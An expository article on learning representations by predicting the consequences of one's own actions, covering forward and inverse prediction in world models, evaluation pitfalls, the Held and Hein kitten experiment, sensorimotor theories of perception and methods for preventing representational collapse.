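# Learning representations by predicting the consequences of one's own actions

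## What it means to learn from the effects of one's own actions

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a trained network computes from raw input, such as a camera image, and that later tasks use in place of the input. For a long time, good representations usually came from training a network on pictures that people had labelled by hand. Self-supervised methods instead take their training targets from the data, for example by hiding part of a picture and training the network to fill it in, or by training it to predict the next frame of a video. An agent that acts can also get targets from the effects of its actions. When a robot arm moves and the camera image changes, the movement and the change together make a training example that nobody had to label. A network can learn to predict the change from the movement, or the movement from the change, and its features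 may then come to represent what the arm can affect.

Psychologists tied perception to movement long before anyone trained a neural network this way. *Loss is its own Reward* (Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2016) used both kinds of prediction to pretrain agents that play Atari games. By 2026 the same objectives had become common in world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment changes, usually given the agent's actions.

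### The record and the three objectives

At time $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its sensors. It performs an action $a_t$, such as a motor command or a joystick push, and receives the next observation $o_{t+1}$. The triple $(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$ is the basic unit of data. The encoder $f$ is the network that turns an observation into its representation, $z_t = f(o_t)$. Some encoders also take earlier observations as input, because a single frame can leave out important information, such as how fast an object is moving. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing $z_t$ with the state of the world. The state belongs to the environment, the network builds $z_t$ from a partial view of it, and the two need not match one to one.

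*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) trains networks on a simple scene, a white square 64 pixels on a side with two coloured dots on it. The agent's action is a pair of numbers $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$, which shifts one dot by up to 16 pixels along each axis. The other dot moves at random, whatever the agent does. The training data contains 250,000 triples. Four numbers describe the scene completely, two for each dot. The position of the first dot is a controllable feature, meaning a property that the agent's actions can change, while the position of the random dot is an exogenous feature, which the actions don't affect.

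Passive prediction leaves the action out and predicts the next observation from the earlier ones, written $o_{\le t}$:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t})$$

Forward prediction adds the action:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t},\, a_t)$$

Inverse prediction starts from the observations before and after, and recovers the action between them:

$$p(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, o_{t+1})$$

In the two-dot scene, every shift is drawn independently at random, so a passive predictor minimizes squared error by predicting that neither dot moves. Its prediction for the controlled dot is typically off by nine or ten pixels along each axis. A forward predictor is given the controlled dot's shift and can place that dot exactly, but it does no better than the passive predictor on the random dot. An inverse predictor can recover the shift by subtracting the controlled dot's old position from its new one.

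The three formulas are closely related. By the chain rule of probability, as Zhu points out, the joint distribution of the action and the next observation splits in two ways:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid o_{\le t}) = p(a_t \mid o_{\le t})\; p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t}, a_t) = p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{\le t})\; p(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, o_{t+1})$$

The factor $p(a_t \mid o_{\le t})$ is the policy, the rule used to choose actions when the data was gathered. Summing over actions shows that passive prediction is an average of forward predictions, weighted by that policy. The predictions of a model trained on video alone therefore depend on how whoever was acting in the video tended to act, and the model gives no direct way to predict what would follow from a different action.

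Many recent systems predict representations instead of pixels. Ivashkov and colleagues train a forward network $g$, an inverse network $h$ and the encoder together, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the inverse term. That term also guards against collapse, the failure in which the encoder maps every observation to nearly the same representation. After training on the two-dot scene, their 64-number representation varied appreciably in only two directions, as many as the controlled dot has coordinates. The encoder had dropped the random dot.

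### What counts as a label

Shelhamer and colleagues write supervised learning as minimising $\mathbb{E}[L(f(x), y)]$, where a person supplies the annotation $y$ for the input $x$. In self-supervised learning, a function $s$ computes a "surrogate annotation" from the data, so the objective becomes $\mathbb{E}[L(f(x), s(x))]$. The training procedure is otherwise the same. Forward prediction uses the next observation as its label and inverse prediction uses the action, and the agent records both as it acts.

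The vocabulary is confusing because roboticists often call the recorded actions themselves "action labels". Zhu uses the term this way and notes that these labels can be expensive to collect at scale, particularly with physical machines, while passive video is abundant. A robot that logs its own commands produces these labels automatically, but buying and running the robot costs money. Internet videos usually come with no record of the actions.

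The narrower term "reward-free data" means records of observations and actions without any score for success. Ivashkov and colleagues' method learns from such data without task labels or information about which policy produced it. People still made several decisions that influence what the network learns.

What a model learns from the effects of its actions depends partly on the choice of body and action space. Ivashkov and colleagues test this with a small triangle that slides and turns on a plane, keeping the visual world the same and varying only which movements count as actions. With no actions, the representation collapses. When only sliding counts as an action, a picture reconstructed from the features shows a round blur in the right place. When turning counts too, the reconstruction is a sharp triangle pointing the right way.

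Another is the policy that gathered the data. The same study trains on four simulated tasks. In TwoRoom, a script steers a point through a doorway and then to a goal. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block, and the data are 20,000 expert demonstrations. For Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the data come from an agent trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that maximises reward. The Reacher triples therefore record behaviour shaped by reward, even though they contain no rewards.

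Task success affects which model is chosen, even though it never enters the training loss. Ivashkov and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each task, using a sweep that measured how often planning succeeded. The chosen values ranged from 0.1 to 30, and the best setting for TwoRoom left Reacher at nearly random performance.

The recorded actions must be matched carefully to the pictures. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reimplemented LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from pixels and actions, on TwoRoom, where the actions move a point. The training clips keep one picture in every five steps, and the first attempt paired each gap with a single action instead of all five. The displacement implied by that action was wrong by a median of about 26 units, while the point typically moved about 13. The training loss barely fell. After Singh corrected this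 error and some of the input preprocessing, the loss on held-out data fell by a factor of 36.

The actions are not always the learner's own. The agent in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) collects its own triples, using its current policy as it explores, but most recent world-model studies learn from logs that some other policy left behind. Some work in computer vision treats the measured motion of a camera as the action, even when the camera is on a car driven by a human. The same formulas apply in these cases, but the statistics of the data can differ. Suppose the person steering the controlled dot always chased the random one. The random dot's position would then carry information about the action, and an encoder trained on inverse prediction could keep that position even though the agent has no influence over it. Ivashkov and colleagues list this kind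 of biased policy among the limitations of their method.

### Four tests of usefulness

The prediction itself is seldom the goal. Researchers want features that help with something else, and they test for that in four main ways.

A probe is a small model, often a linear regression, trained on frozen features to find out what information they contain. Ivashkov and colleagues fit theirs on 25,000 representations, test it on another 5,000, and report $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe accounts for. In the two-dot scene, a probe could recover the controlled dot's position almost perfectly but would fail on the random dot's. For photographs, the usual probe is a linear classifier that sorts them into object categories.

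Fine-tuning with few labels continues training the encoder, or just its last layers, on a modest number of labelled examples. It measures how good a starting point the features are, so an encoder can score well for information that a linear probe cannot extract.

In policy learning, researchers train a network, called the policy, to map features to actions, usually by imitating demonstrations. They then run the policy and count how often it completes the task. They may freeze the encoder or train it along with the policy.

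Planning uses the forward predictor as well as the encoder. The planner encodes the current picture and a picture of the goal, proposes many action sequences, and uses the forward predictor to predict the final representation for each. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between that representation and the goal's. In the setup of Ivashkov and colleagues, the planner draws 300 sequences, keeps the best 30, draws new ones close to those, and repeats this 30 times before the agent moves.

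### Why a good score need not carry over

Probing and fine-tuning reward different properties, even in ordinary image recognition, where no actions are involved. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) trains networks to fill in hidden patches of photographs. When the researchers deepened the part that fills in the patches from one block to eight, linear probe accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, but accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed, from 84.8% to 84.9%. They concluded that the two measures are "largely uncorrelated". Fine-tuning can also fail when labels are scarce. In *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022), a very large network trained to fill in patches overfitted so badly when just its last block was fine-tuned that accuracy fell to chance, and only a linear classifier on frozen features gave a usable score.

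A probe can also measure the wrong thing. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on each of nine pretrained encoders and checked which quick measurements of the encoders predicted the policies' success. Accuracy at classifying everyday photographs did not, with a correlation that averaged −0.02 over four simulated settings and ranged from −0.66 to 0.59. The correlation averaged 0.75 for a probe of the scene's physical state, such as the positions and shapes of objects and the pose of the arm.

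The measured benefit of pretraining an encoder can also depend on whether the encoder may adapt while the policy is trained. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small policy that completes 97.0% of the trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Freezing its pretrained encoder lowered success by 19.8 points, to slightly below the 78.1% that the same policy reached with a randomly initialised encoder that learned along with it. Compared with random initialisation, pretraining therefore added almost 19 points when the encoder could adapt, but gave no benefit when it was frozen. These results come from one training seed. *Patch Policy* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of frozen tests, since its ranking of several frozen encoders stayed much the same when the policy architecture changed. This supports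 trusting a ranking across policy designs, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold if the encoders could adapt.

Planning depends on distances in the representation, which a linear probe's score does not measure. An encoder could store the controlled dot's position exactly but multiply the horizontal coordinate by 100. A linear probe would divide by 100 and score perfectly. But a planner that ranks outcomes by their distance from the target in the representation would choose a plan that ends 50 pixels above the target over one that ends one pixel to its side.

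Trained models show a similar mismatch between probe scores and planning success. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, compared four versions of one world model on Push-T. Their probe scores differed by at most 0.03 in $R^2$, while planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. They also measured how well the model's distances ranked candidate plans by their real outcomes. The rank correlation was 0.28 for the weakest version and about 0.41 to 0.42 for the others. This explains only part of the gap, because two versions with almost equal correlations, 0.420 and 0.412, succeeded 64.0% and 92.7% of the time. Conversely, Ivashkov and colleagues found that on Push-T a linear probe recovered the block's orientation much less well from their model than from a rival trained without the inverse term (0.66 against 0.93), yet the two planned about equally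 well.

A planning score is also harder to interpret because it depends on the search and the test conditions as well as the model. In the PointMaze maze task in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), the agent succeeded 77.1% of the time when it committed to a single plan and 91.0% when it could replan along the way. Singh tested LeWorldModel's released weights with the same planner and the same fifty episodes, changing only how the test set the goal, and success dropped from 84% to 8%.

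Accurate one-step prediction does not guarantee good planning. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes models that predict a single step from models whose predictions stay usable when chained together, and treats the second as a distinct capability. Singh's comparison of three trained models, on one task with one seed each, supports this distinction. The largest one-step error was seven times the smallest. For nearby goals, the more accurate model always planned better. For distant goals, the least accurate model planned best by a wide margin, and the other two finished farther from the goal than an agent acting at random. Singh therefore reports every planning figure with its goal distance and step budget.

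## The argument that perception is learned through action

The psychologists' case for learning from the effects of movement begins with an ambiguity in the signal from the retina. When the eye turns to the right, the signal can be the same as if the scene had moved to the left. Train passengers sometimes notice this when the train on the next track pulls out and, for a second or two, their own seems to be rolling backwards.

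The brain can also use the command it sent to turn the eye. Physiologists call a retained copy of such a command an efference copy. Suppose a command to turn the eye ten degrees to the right is always followed by the image sliding left by a certain amount. When the brain sends that command, it can attribute that much of the slide to the eye's movement and any remainder to the world. Over many movements, a creature can learn many of these regularities, called sensorimotor contingencies, which are lawful relations between its movements and the resulting changes in what it senses. For instance, walking forward makes the image expand, and blinking blanks it.

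The next step is the disputed claim that relating commands to changes reveals structure that can't be learned from the sensory stream alone. This is clearly true in some cases but can't be true in all. When the eye turns, the whole image shifts together, whereas a passing dog shifts only part of it, so someone who had only the images could often work out what had moved. But suppose that in the earlier scene with two dots, one of which the agent shifts, both dots make random jumps of the same kind. An observer without the commands could never learn which dot the agent controls.

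The argument has weak, middle and strong versions. The weak version is that someone who knows their own movements learns to perceive faster or better than someone who only watches. The middle version is that some structure can be learned only with information about one's own actions. The strong version is that perceiving consists in mastering sensorimotor contingencies, so action is part of perception itself as well as part of how we learn to perceive.

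### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on the subject. They raised kittens in darkness and then, for about three hours a day, put them two at a time into a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten could walk around in a harness attached to one end of a pivoting bar. The other sat in a small gondola at the opposite end, and a linkage moved the gondola to match the first kitten's steps and turns. Both kittens therefore saw much the same thing, but only the first could change its view by walking.

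Held and Hein then tested the kittens. The walkers stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface and blinked at approaching objects. On the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far beneath the other, they stepped down on the shallow side. The riders did not reach out with their paws, and on the cliff they chose the two sides about equally often. After two days of walking freely in a lit room, they passed the tests too.

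The tests don't establish that the riders never learned to see, because every one of them requires the kitten to do something in response to what it sees. A kitten that saw depth but had never learned how far a paw must travel to reach a surface at a given apparent distance would fail the paw test too. Held and Hein's title uses the more careful phrase "visually guided behaviour". The quick recovery also fits the idea that the riders lacked a link between vision and movement, although it doesn't exclude a visual deficit that two days of practice could repair.

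Attention is another possible confound. Nothing a rider did changed what came next, so it had less reason than a walker to look at the stripes. The riders' pupils reacted normally and their eyes followed moving objects, which makes a gross defect of the eyes unlikely but is little evidence of how closely they attended in the drum. A difference in attention could produce a difference in learning even if efference copies played no role.

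The riders were also less passive than usually described, because they could still move their eyes. Hein later reported that he and a colleague had found kittens could not acquire visually guided reaching with a foreleg until they had acquired visually guided walking. He then immobilised kittens' eyes to test whether eye movements provide an innate link on which all visually coordinated movement depends. If they do, the riders in the gondola still had the most basic link between movement and vision, and the 1963 experiment compared kittens that had both eye movements and walking with kittens that had eye movements alone. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that self-produced movement matters for acquiring visually guided behaviour, and weaker evidence about vision itself.

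### Turning an object or watching it turn

A study with people avoids part of this difficulty, because the test required no skill beyond pressing a key. Harman, Humphrey and Goodale (1999), in *Active manual control of object views facilitates visual recognition*, showed 22 students unfamiliar three-dimensional objects on a computer screen for 20 seconds each. Each student rotated ten of the objects freely with a trackball. For the other ten, the student watched a recording of the previous participant rotating the same object. Across the group, students therefore saw the same images for the same amount of time whether they were rotating the objects or watching. At test, they saw still pictures of the 20 studied objects and 20 new ones, each from four angles, and pressed a key to indicate whether they had studied the object.

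The students recognised objects they had turned faster than objects they had watched, and the difference appeared at three of the four test angles. Accuracy did not differ. It was low in both conditions because the researchers had made the new objects similar to the studied ones to lengthen response times. The result supports a fairly modest form of the weak conclusion. It does not support the middle one, because the watchers learned to tell the objects apart as accurately as the turners did.

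Turning helped, but the reason is less clear. Harman and colleagues suggest that the motor commands to the hand let a person anticipate the next view and relate it to the last, or that turning lets a person test predictions about how the image will deform. Both explanations depend on the relation between a command and its effect. But Harman and colleagues also point out that people in control can concentrate just when a useful view arrives, which watchers can do less well because they don't know what is coming. On that account, the benefit comes from choosing what to see and when, rather than from learning a sensorimotor contingency.

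Later work from the same line of research tends to support choice as the explanation. People turning an object spend most of their time on "plan views", in which its long axis points straight at them or lies straight across their line of sight. James et al. (2001) restricted which views people could explore and found faster recognition after active exploration of plan views than after active exploration of the angles in between. They proposed that the active advantage may come from spending more time on plan views. This can't fully explain the 1999 result, because the recordings showed the watchers the same plan views for just as long, though the watchers couldn't choose when to see them. James et al. (2002), who repeated the comparison in virtual reality, suggested that the benefit may come from control over which views a person can focus on.

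The gain in speed itself seems solid. *The importance of multisensory-motor learning on subsequent visual recognition* (2024) takes it as established, and Kyler and James (2024) now ask what touch adds when people handle an object while studying it, which trackball experiments cannot show. An experiment by Simons and Wang (1998), which Harman and colleagues cite, suggests a similar benefit for whole scenes. People memorised the layout of objects on a round table and noticed changes more easily after walking to a new viewpoint than after the table had turned by the same angle.

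### Counting the dimensions of space

Assessing the middle conclusion requires a case where we can say exactly what the stream leaves out. The mathematician Henri Poincaré supplied the idea for one in 1895, when he asked how a brain with access only to its own sensations and commands could arrive at the notion of space. Sensory changes that occur without any command come from outside, and a person can undo some of them by moving. If a lamp moves a metre away, a person can walk a metre after it and see what they saw before, but if the lamp turns from red to blue, no movement brings the red back. Poincaré called the changes that a movement can cancel displacements, and he took them to be the origin of our idea of space.

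Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned this into a calculation that an organism could carry out without knowing anything in advance about its body or its surroundings. The result is the dimension of "what the organism will call physical space". Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, set out the derivation. Let $M$ be the configuration of the body, $E$ the configuration of the surroundings and $S$ the full list of sensory signals. Some unknown law connects them:

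$$S = \varphi(M, E)$$

For small changes around a starting point, the change in the signals is a sum of two parts:

$$dS = \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial M}\, dM + \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial E}\, dE$$

Now let only the body move, and count how many independent directions of sensory change turn up. Call that number $m$. Let only the surroundings change and count again, to get $e$. Let both change and call the count $b$. The body's changes and the surroundings' changes each fill a flat subspace of the space of possible sensory changes. A standard result in linear algebra is that two subspaces taken together have as many dimensions as the two separately, minus the dimensions they share. If $d$ is the number they share, then $b = m + e - d$, or

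$$d = m + e - b$$

The shared directions are sensory changes that either the body or the surroundings could have caused. These are the changes that a movement can cancel, so $d$ counts Poincaré's displacements.

The example that Laflaquière and colleagues simulate is small enough to check by hand. A head can rotate about three axes, and so can each of its two eyes, so the body can move in nine ways. The surroundings are three points of light on a sphere around the head, and each can slide in two directions, so the lights can move in six ways. If every combination produced a different sensation, sensations would vary in fifteen ways. But when the head and all the lights rotate together, which they can do in three independent ways, nothing changes on the retinas. So $b$ is 12, and $9 + 6 - 12 = 3$, the number of rotations. If the head and the lights could also shift position, the answer would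 be 6, for three rotations and three translations.

A learner who has the sensory stream without the commands sees only the mixture, and could at best obtain $b = 12$ from it. The same number would result if the body contributed six dimensions, the surroundings contributed six, and the two did not overlap, in which case there would be no displacements and $d$ would be zero. To obtain $m$ and $e$, the learner has to sort the changes by their cause, and the commands make that possible.

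In a follow-up simulation, the learner knew even less about its body. Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, simulated a rat's head with 80 light-sensitive cells, two ears and eight whiskers. A random matrix mixed these 90 signals into 300 numbers, and another turned 300 motor outputs into 16 settings of the head, eyes, pupils and eyelids. The algorithm received both lists of 300 numbers with no indication of what any of them meant. It found 14 dimensions for the body rather than 16, because the pupil and eyelid of each eye both only change how much light enters it. It found 27 for the surroundings, which were nine lights moving in three dimensions, and 35 for both together. That gives $14 + 27 - 35 = 6$, and the six movements it recovered moved the head rigidly, without the uncoordinated twitching of eyes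 and lids that random commands produced.

The scrambling makes no difference because the method relies only on knowing which combined changes of body and surroundings leave the signals the same. Philipona and colleagues illustrate this with a sensor of unknown type near a single light. Its readings depend on how it was built, but physics makes them equal at all points the same distance from the light. Any re-encoding of the signals that loses no information preserves such equalities.

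An organism can measure $e$ by holding its own command steady, but it can't hold the world still while it measures $m$. The simulations freeze the surroundings. A real animal would have to wait for a quiet moment, perhaps by keeping still first and checking that nothing changes. The counting is also numerically delicate. Laflaquière and colleagues found that the linear method worked well when movements stayed within a millionth of a degree and got worse as the movements grew, because the subspaces are flat only for tiny changes. Their first nonlinear substitute never got $m$ or $b$ right in 100 trials. The software in the Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which reimplements the 2003 method, comes with a printed sample run that counts 10, 5 and 11. These counts give 10 + 5 − 11 = 4, but the answer should be 6 because the simulated eyes and lights move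 in three dimensions.

The method counts whatever changes the body can compensate for. For creatures like us these are mostly spatial, but the formula also counts those that aren't. The Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms* includes an organism that can open and close its own pupils while the lights vary in brightness. Narrowing the pupil cancels a brightening of the light, so this organism should obtain one dimension more than space has.

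Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) argue for the middle conclusion more directly in *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants*. The same movements produce totally different sensations in a different environment, so the sensations by themselves mostly reflect what is in the room. The paper's simulated arm carries a retina at its tip and has more joints than it needs, so many combinations of joint angles put the retina in the same place at the same tilt. Those combinations are interchangeable in every environment, because they always produce the same sensation as each other. Once the agent groups them together, the set of groups has the shape of a plane combined with a circle, which corresponds to the retina's position and orientation.

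I think the middle conclusion holds for learners set up like this, except that the learner doesn't have to choose the movements. The calculation requires information about which changes the body caused, and an observer who received someone else's commands along with that person's sensations could compute the same three counts. For the same reason, researchers can train networks on the measured motion of a camera that somebody else is steering.

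### Seeing as a skill

Kevin O'Regan, the psychologist who co-wrote the 2003 calculation, had already drawn the strong conclusion with the philosopher Alva Noë in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001). They propose that seeing is a way of exploring the world, and that it depends on knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies. They reject the common view that we see because the brain builds and activates an internal picture of the world, arguing that activating such a picture does not explain why we experience seeing at all.

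O'Regan and Noë introduce the idea with a story about engineers who steer an underwater vessel by remote control. A monster has scrambled the cable, so that no lever has its usual effect and no dial shows its usual reading. By pressing buttons and watching how the panel changes, the engineers can work out which lights belong to the cameras and which buttons drive the motors. O'Regan and Noë believe the brain is in a similar position, because nothing about a nerve impulse marks it as visual or auditory. The traditional explanation of the difference between seeing and hearing is that the two kinds of signal travel along different nerves to different brain areas, but then one has to explain why one area produces seeing and the other hearing.

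O'Regan and Noë describe the senses as "constituted by distinct patterns of sensorimotor contingency". Turning the eyes shifts and distorts the image on the retina but does not affect sound. Turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. These patterns depend on the sensory apparatus, while others depend on the objects perceived. A coin looks elliptical when tilted, and a pitcher's handle disappears behind it as it turns. O'Regan and Noë identify an object's visual shape with the laws that the brain extracts from the set of all the distortions the object would undergo if it or the viewer moved.

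A straight line shows how such a law can be independent of the brain's code. If the eye moves along a long straight line, the same receptors receive the same light before and after, so the signal doesn't change. This would still hold if the optic nerve were a random tangle or the retina were corrugated. As with the virtual rat, the encoding is arbitrary, but it doesn't determine which movements leave the signal unchanged.

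Mastery of the contingencies is know-how that people usually can't put into words. Nobody can list the distortions of a curved surface, yet a person with new glasses notices for a while that things seem to swim when the head turns. O'Regan and Noë explain mastery with a missile that keeps its target in view. Its guidance system is tuned to the way the image shifts when the missile turns and shrinks when it slows. If the system breaks, the camera still delivers the picture, but the missile can't use it properly.

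Seeing in the full sense takes more than being tuned in this way. A driver deep in conversation steers by the car in front without noticing that it is red. On O'Regan and Noë's account, the driver becomes visually aware of the colour when using it to think, plan or speak. Critics have objected that this ties experience too closely to attention, since we seem to have some experience of things we aren't attending to. O'Regan and Noë treat awareness as a matter of degree, so they can allow that the driver is faintly aware of the red car. But their account rules out vivid experience of something that plays no part in what the person thinks or does. Whether consciousness includes such experiences is disputed, and the learning experiments don't test it.

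### Perceivers who do not move

People can still see while under a muscle relaxant or while being pushed in a wheelchair. These cases don't contradict the weak and middle conclusions, which are about learning, because these people have already been moving for years. A person who had never moved at all would be a real test, but people born with severe paralysis don't provide one because they often keep some control of their eyes.

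The strong conclusion is about perceiving itself and needs a different reply, which O'Regan and Noë take from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay. A blind person holds a bottle without moving. The skin adapts until very little sensation comes from the hand, yet the person still feels a bottle there. According to MacKay, this is because the nervous system is tuned to what would happen if the hand moved. Sliding it a little would feel like glass, moving it up would bring it to the narrow neck, and moving it down would bring it to the rough edge of the label. Seeing a bottle is the same sort of state, and a person can be in it while sitting still.

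This works for the motionless viewer, but it fits badly with other claims in the same paper. O'Regan and Noë also require that the animal be exploring its environment and currently exercising its mastery, not merely possessing it. If exercising it means moving, paralysed people who see are a counterexample. If it means only being ready for what movement would bring, a state of the nervous system seems to be enough, and their view differs less from the one they reject, with inner expectations replacing an inner picture.

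An image held perfectly still on the retina fades within seconds and returns if it is made to flicker. Defenders of the account might see the fading as support, but the change the eye needs doesn't have to come from the viewer's own actions.

### Causes of perception and parts of it

Philosophers who resist the strong conclusion think O'Regan and Noë mistake something that produces perception, or helps to, for perception itself. On their view, even if people learn to see by moving, the movement need not be part of seeing, just as a pianist's years of practice are not part of tonight's concert. Lenay and Steiner (2010), in *Beyond the internalist externalist debate*, place this dispute within a wider one about where the physical basis of thought and experience is located. Internalists such as Ned Block, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa put it inside the head. Externalists, including Noë, extend it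 to the body's interactions with its surroundings.

They make the stronger claim because of what it would explain. Whatever brain process we take to be the basis of seeing, we can still ask why it should feel like anything, or like seeing rather than hearing. They use the contingencies to answer the second question. Riding a horse feels different from riding a motorcycle because the rider does different things and different things happen in return, not because horse-riding has a special essence. An internalist can accept most of this, since different contingencies could shape the brain differently as it learns, and the resulting brain states could then account for the difference in experience. The evidence from the kittens, the trackball and the count of dimensions fits this causal account as well as the constitutive one.

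Dreams are a problem for O'Regan and Noë's theory. They mention that blinking has no effect on what a dreamer sees, and suggest that when the usual laws fail in this way, we have the impression that something unusual is going on. Yet most dreamers have visual experiences without noticing anything unusual. In *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*, Blackmore (2001) considered the theory the best attempt so far to explain visual consciousness without an inner theatre where it all comes together, and proposed experiments that might test it.

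It is hard to see how an experiment could settle the narrower point about constitution. Suppose someone's eye muscles stopped responding, but for the next instant their brain remained in exactly the state it would have been in anyway. The movements they were ready to make would no longer have their usual effects. An internalist expects the experience to be unchanged, while someone who thinks that the actual relations between movement and sensation are part of seeing should expect a difference. But anything the person reported about that instant would come from the same brain state whichever view is right, so the report would be the same too.

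## Predicting the next observation from an action

A forward prediction network receives the current observation and the command the agent issued, which is something like an efference copy, and learns to predict the next observation. In the early systems, this prediction was an image.

### Predicting pixels

Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, trained networks to predict the next frame of a game from recent frames and the player's action, using recordings of an agent playing, about 500,000 frames per game. In one version, the first layers turn the last four frames into 2,048 numbers. The network multiplies these by numbers computed from the joystick command, so that each command transforms them differently, and further layers expand the result into a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. The loss is the squared difference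 between that frame and the real one. Small errors grow when a network takes its own output as its next input, so they trained first on predictions one step ahead, then three, then five. In some games the predicted frames stayed realistic for about 100 steps.

For comparison, they trained a network that never received the command. It failed to predict the object that the player controls, but in most games its squared error was not much worse, because that object fills only a small part of the screen. Even the networks that did receive the command had trouble with small objects, such as the bullets in Space Invaders. A bullet that covers ten pixels makes up 0.03% of the frame, so a squared-error loss gives 1,680 times as much weight to a background that fills half the screen, even though a player who overlooks the bullet loses a life. Random events also cause errors that training cannot remove.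 In Seaquest, for example, new objects enter from the left or the right at random, so the network cannot learn to predict the side.

### Collapse

The alternative is to predict the next representation and leave the picture out. With the encoder $f$ and the forward network $g$ from before, the loss is

$$\lVert g(f(o_t), a_t) - f(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The encoder is now free to drop detail that is hard to predict, such as leaves moving in the wind, and the model spends no capacity on drawing it. But the encoder also computes the target. Suppose it maps every observation to the same list of numbers $c$, and $g$ returns $c$ whatever the action:

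$$f(o) = c, \qquad g(c, a) = c \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \lVert c - c \rVert^2 = 0$$

This model reaches the lowest possible loss, although its representation contains no information about the world. Pixel prediction has no such solution, because the network can't change the frame it has to predict.

Training can also go wrong without reaching that point. If the encoder divides all its outputs by ten and $g$ adjusts to match, the loss falls by a factor of 100 but the features are no better. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) distinguish complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the representations still vary but only within a few directions. Having few directions is not always a fault, since the controlled dot in the two-dot scene required only two.

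Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, deliberately caused a collapse by removing the safeguard against it from LeWorldModel, the world model described below. The model's prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but its planning success also fell on all four tasks.

### Blocking the gradient

The first remedies kept the same loss but changed how the weights are updated. The gradient shows how to change each weight to lower the loss. If the researcher blocks the gradient on the target's side, it can still improve the prediction but cannot make the target easier to predict.

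*Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Avila Pires et al., 2020) introduces PBL, a method for agents that explore three-dimensional mazes and solve puzzles. A recurrent network summarises everything the agent has seen and done. The agent uses this summary and its next actions to predict the representations of observations up to 20 steps ahead. A second loss works in the other direction, training each observation's representation to predict the summary at the same moment. Guo and colleagues suggest that this avoids collapse because both networks start with random weights. The output of a random network already depends on its input, so predicting it takes information about that input from the start. To test this, they added a target that stayed random throughout, which makes complete collapse impossible, and the agent scored the same. However,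 with random targets alone and no second loss, predicting further ahead brought no benefit.

SPR, from Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, keeps a second copy of the encoder to compute the targets. No gradient reaches this copy. Its weights $\theta_m$ follow the main encoder's weights $\theta_o$ by a running average:

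$$\theta_m \leftarrow \tau\, \theta_m + (1 - \tau)\, \theta_o$$

With $\tau = 0.99$, the copy moves 1% of the way at each update. The design follows BYOL, a method for learning from photographs introduced in *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020). Schwarzer and colleagues added the prediction loss to an agent that learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1, the median score across games rose from 0.346 to 0.415. When they let the gradient into the targets, the median fell to 0.278, lower than without the prediction loss. Their loss compares only the directions of the two representations, so the encoder can't reduce it by shrinking its outputs. Replacing it with a plain squared distance brought the median down to 0.040.

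Why blocking works is less clear. The constant encoder still has the lowest possible loss, and *Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) points out that BYOL should in theory collapse to it but never does. The copy may not need to change slowly. When SPR also altered its training images at random, it did best with $\tau = 0$, which makes the target encoder an exact copy of the current encoder with the gradient blocked. BYOL learns very poor features at that setting. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that learning from reward at the same time prevents collapse in SPR.

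### Penalties on the spread

A different approach is to change the loss so that the constant encoder no longer minimises it. *VICReg* (2021), another method for photographs, adds two penalties computed over a batch of representations with $D$ numbers each:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j} \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j) + 0.0001}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j \neq k} \mathrm{Cov}(z_j, z_k)^2$$

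The first penalty pushes each number to have a standard deviation of at least 1 across the batch. A constant encoder has zero variance, so its penalty is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An encoder could still avoid this penalty by computing one useful feature and repeating it $D$ times, so the second penalty discourages this by penalizing numbers that vary together.

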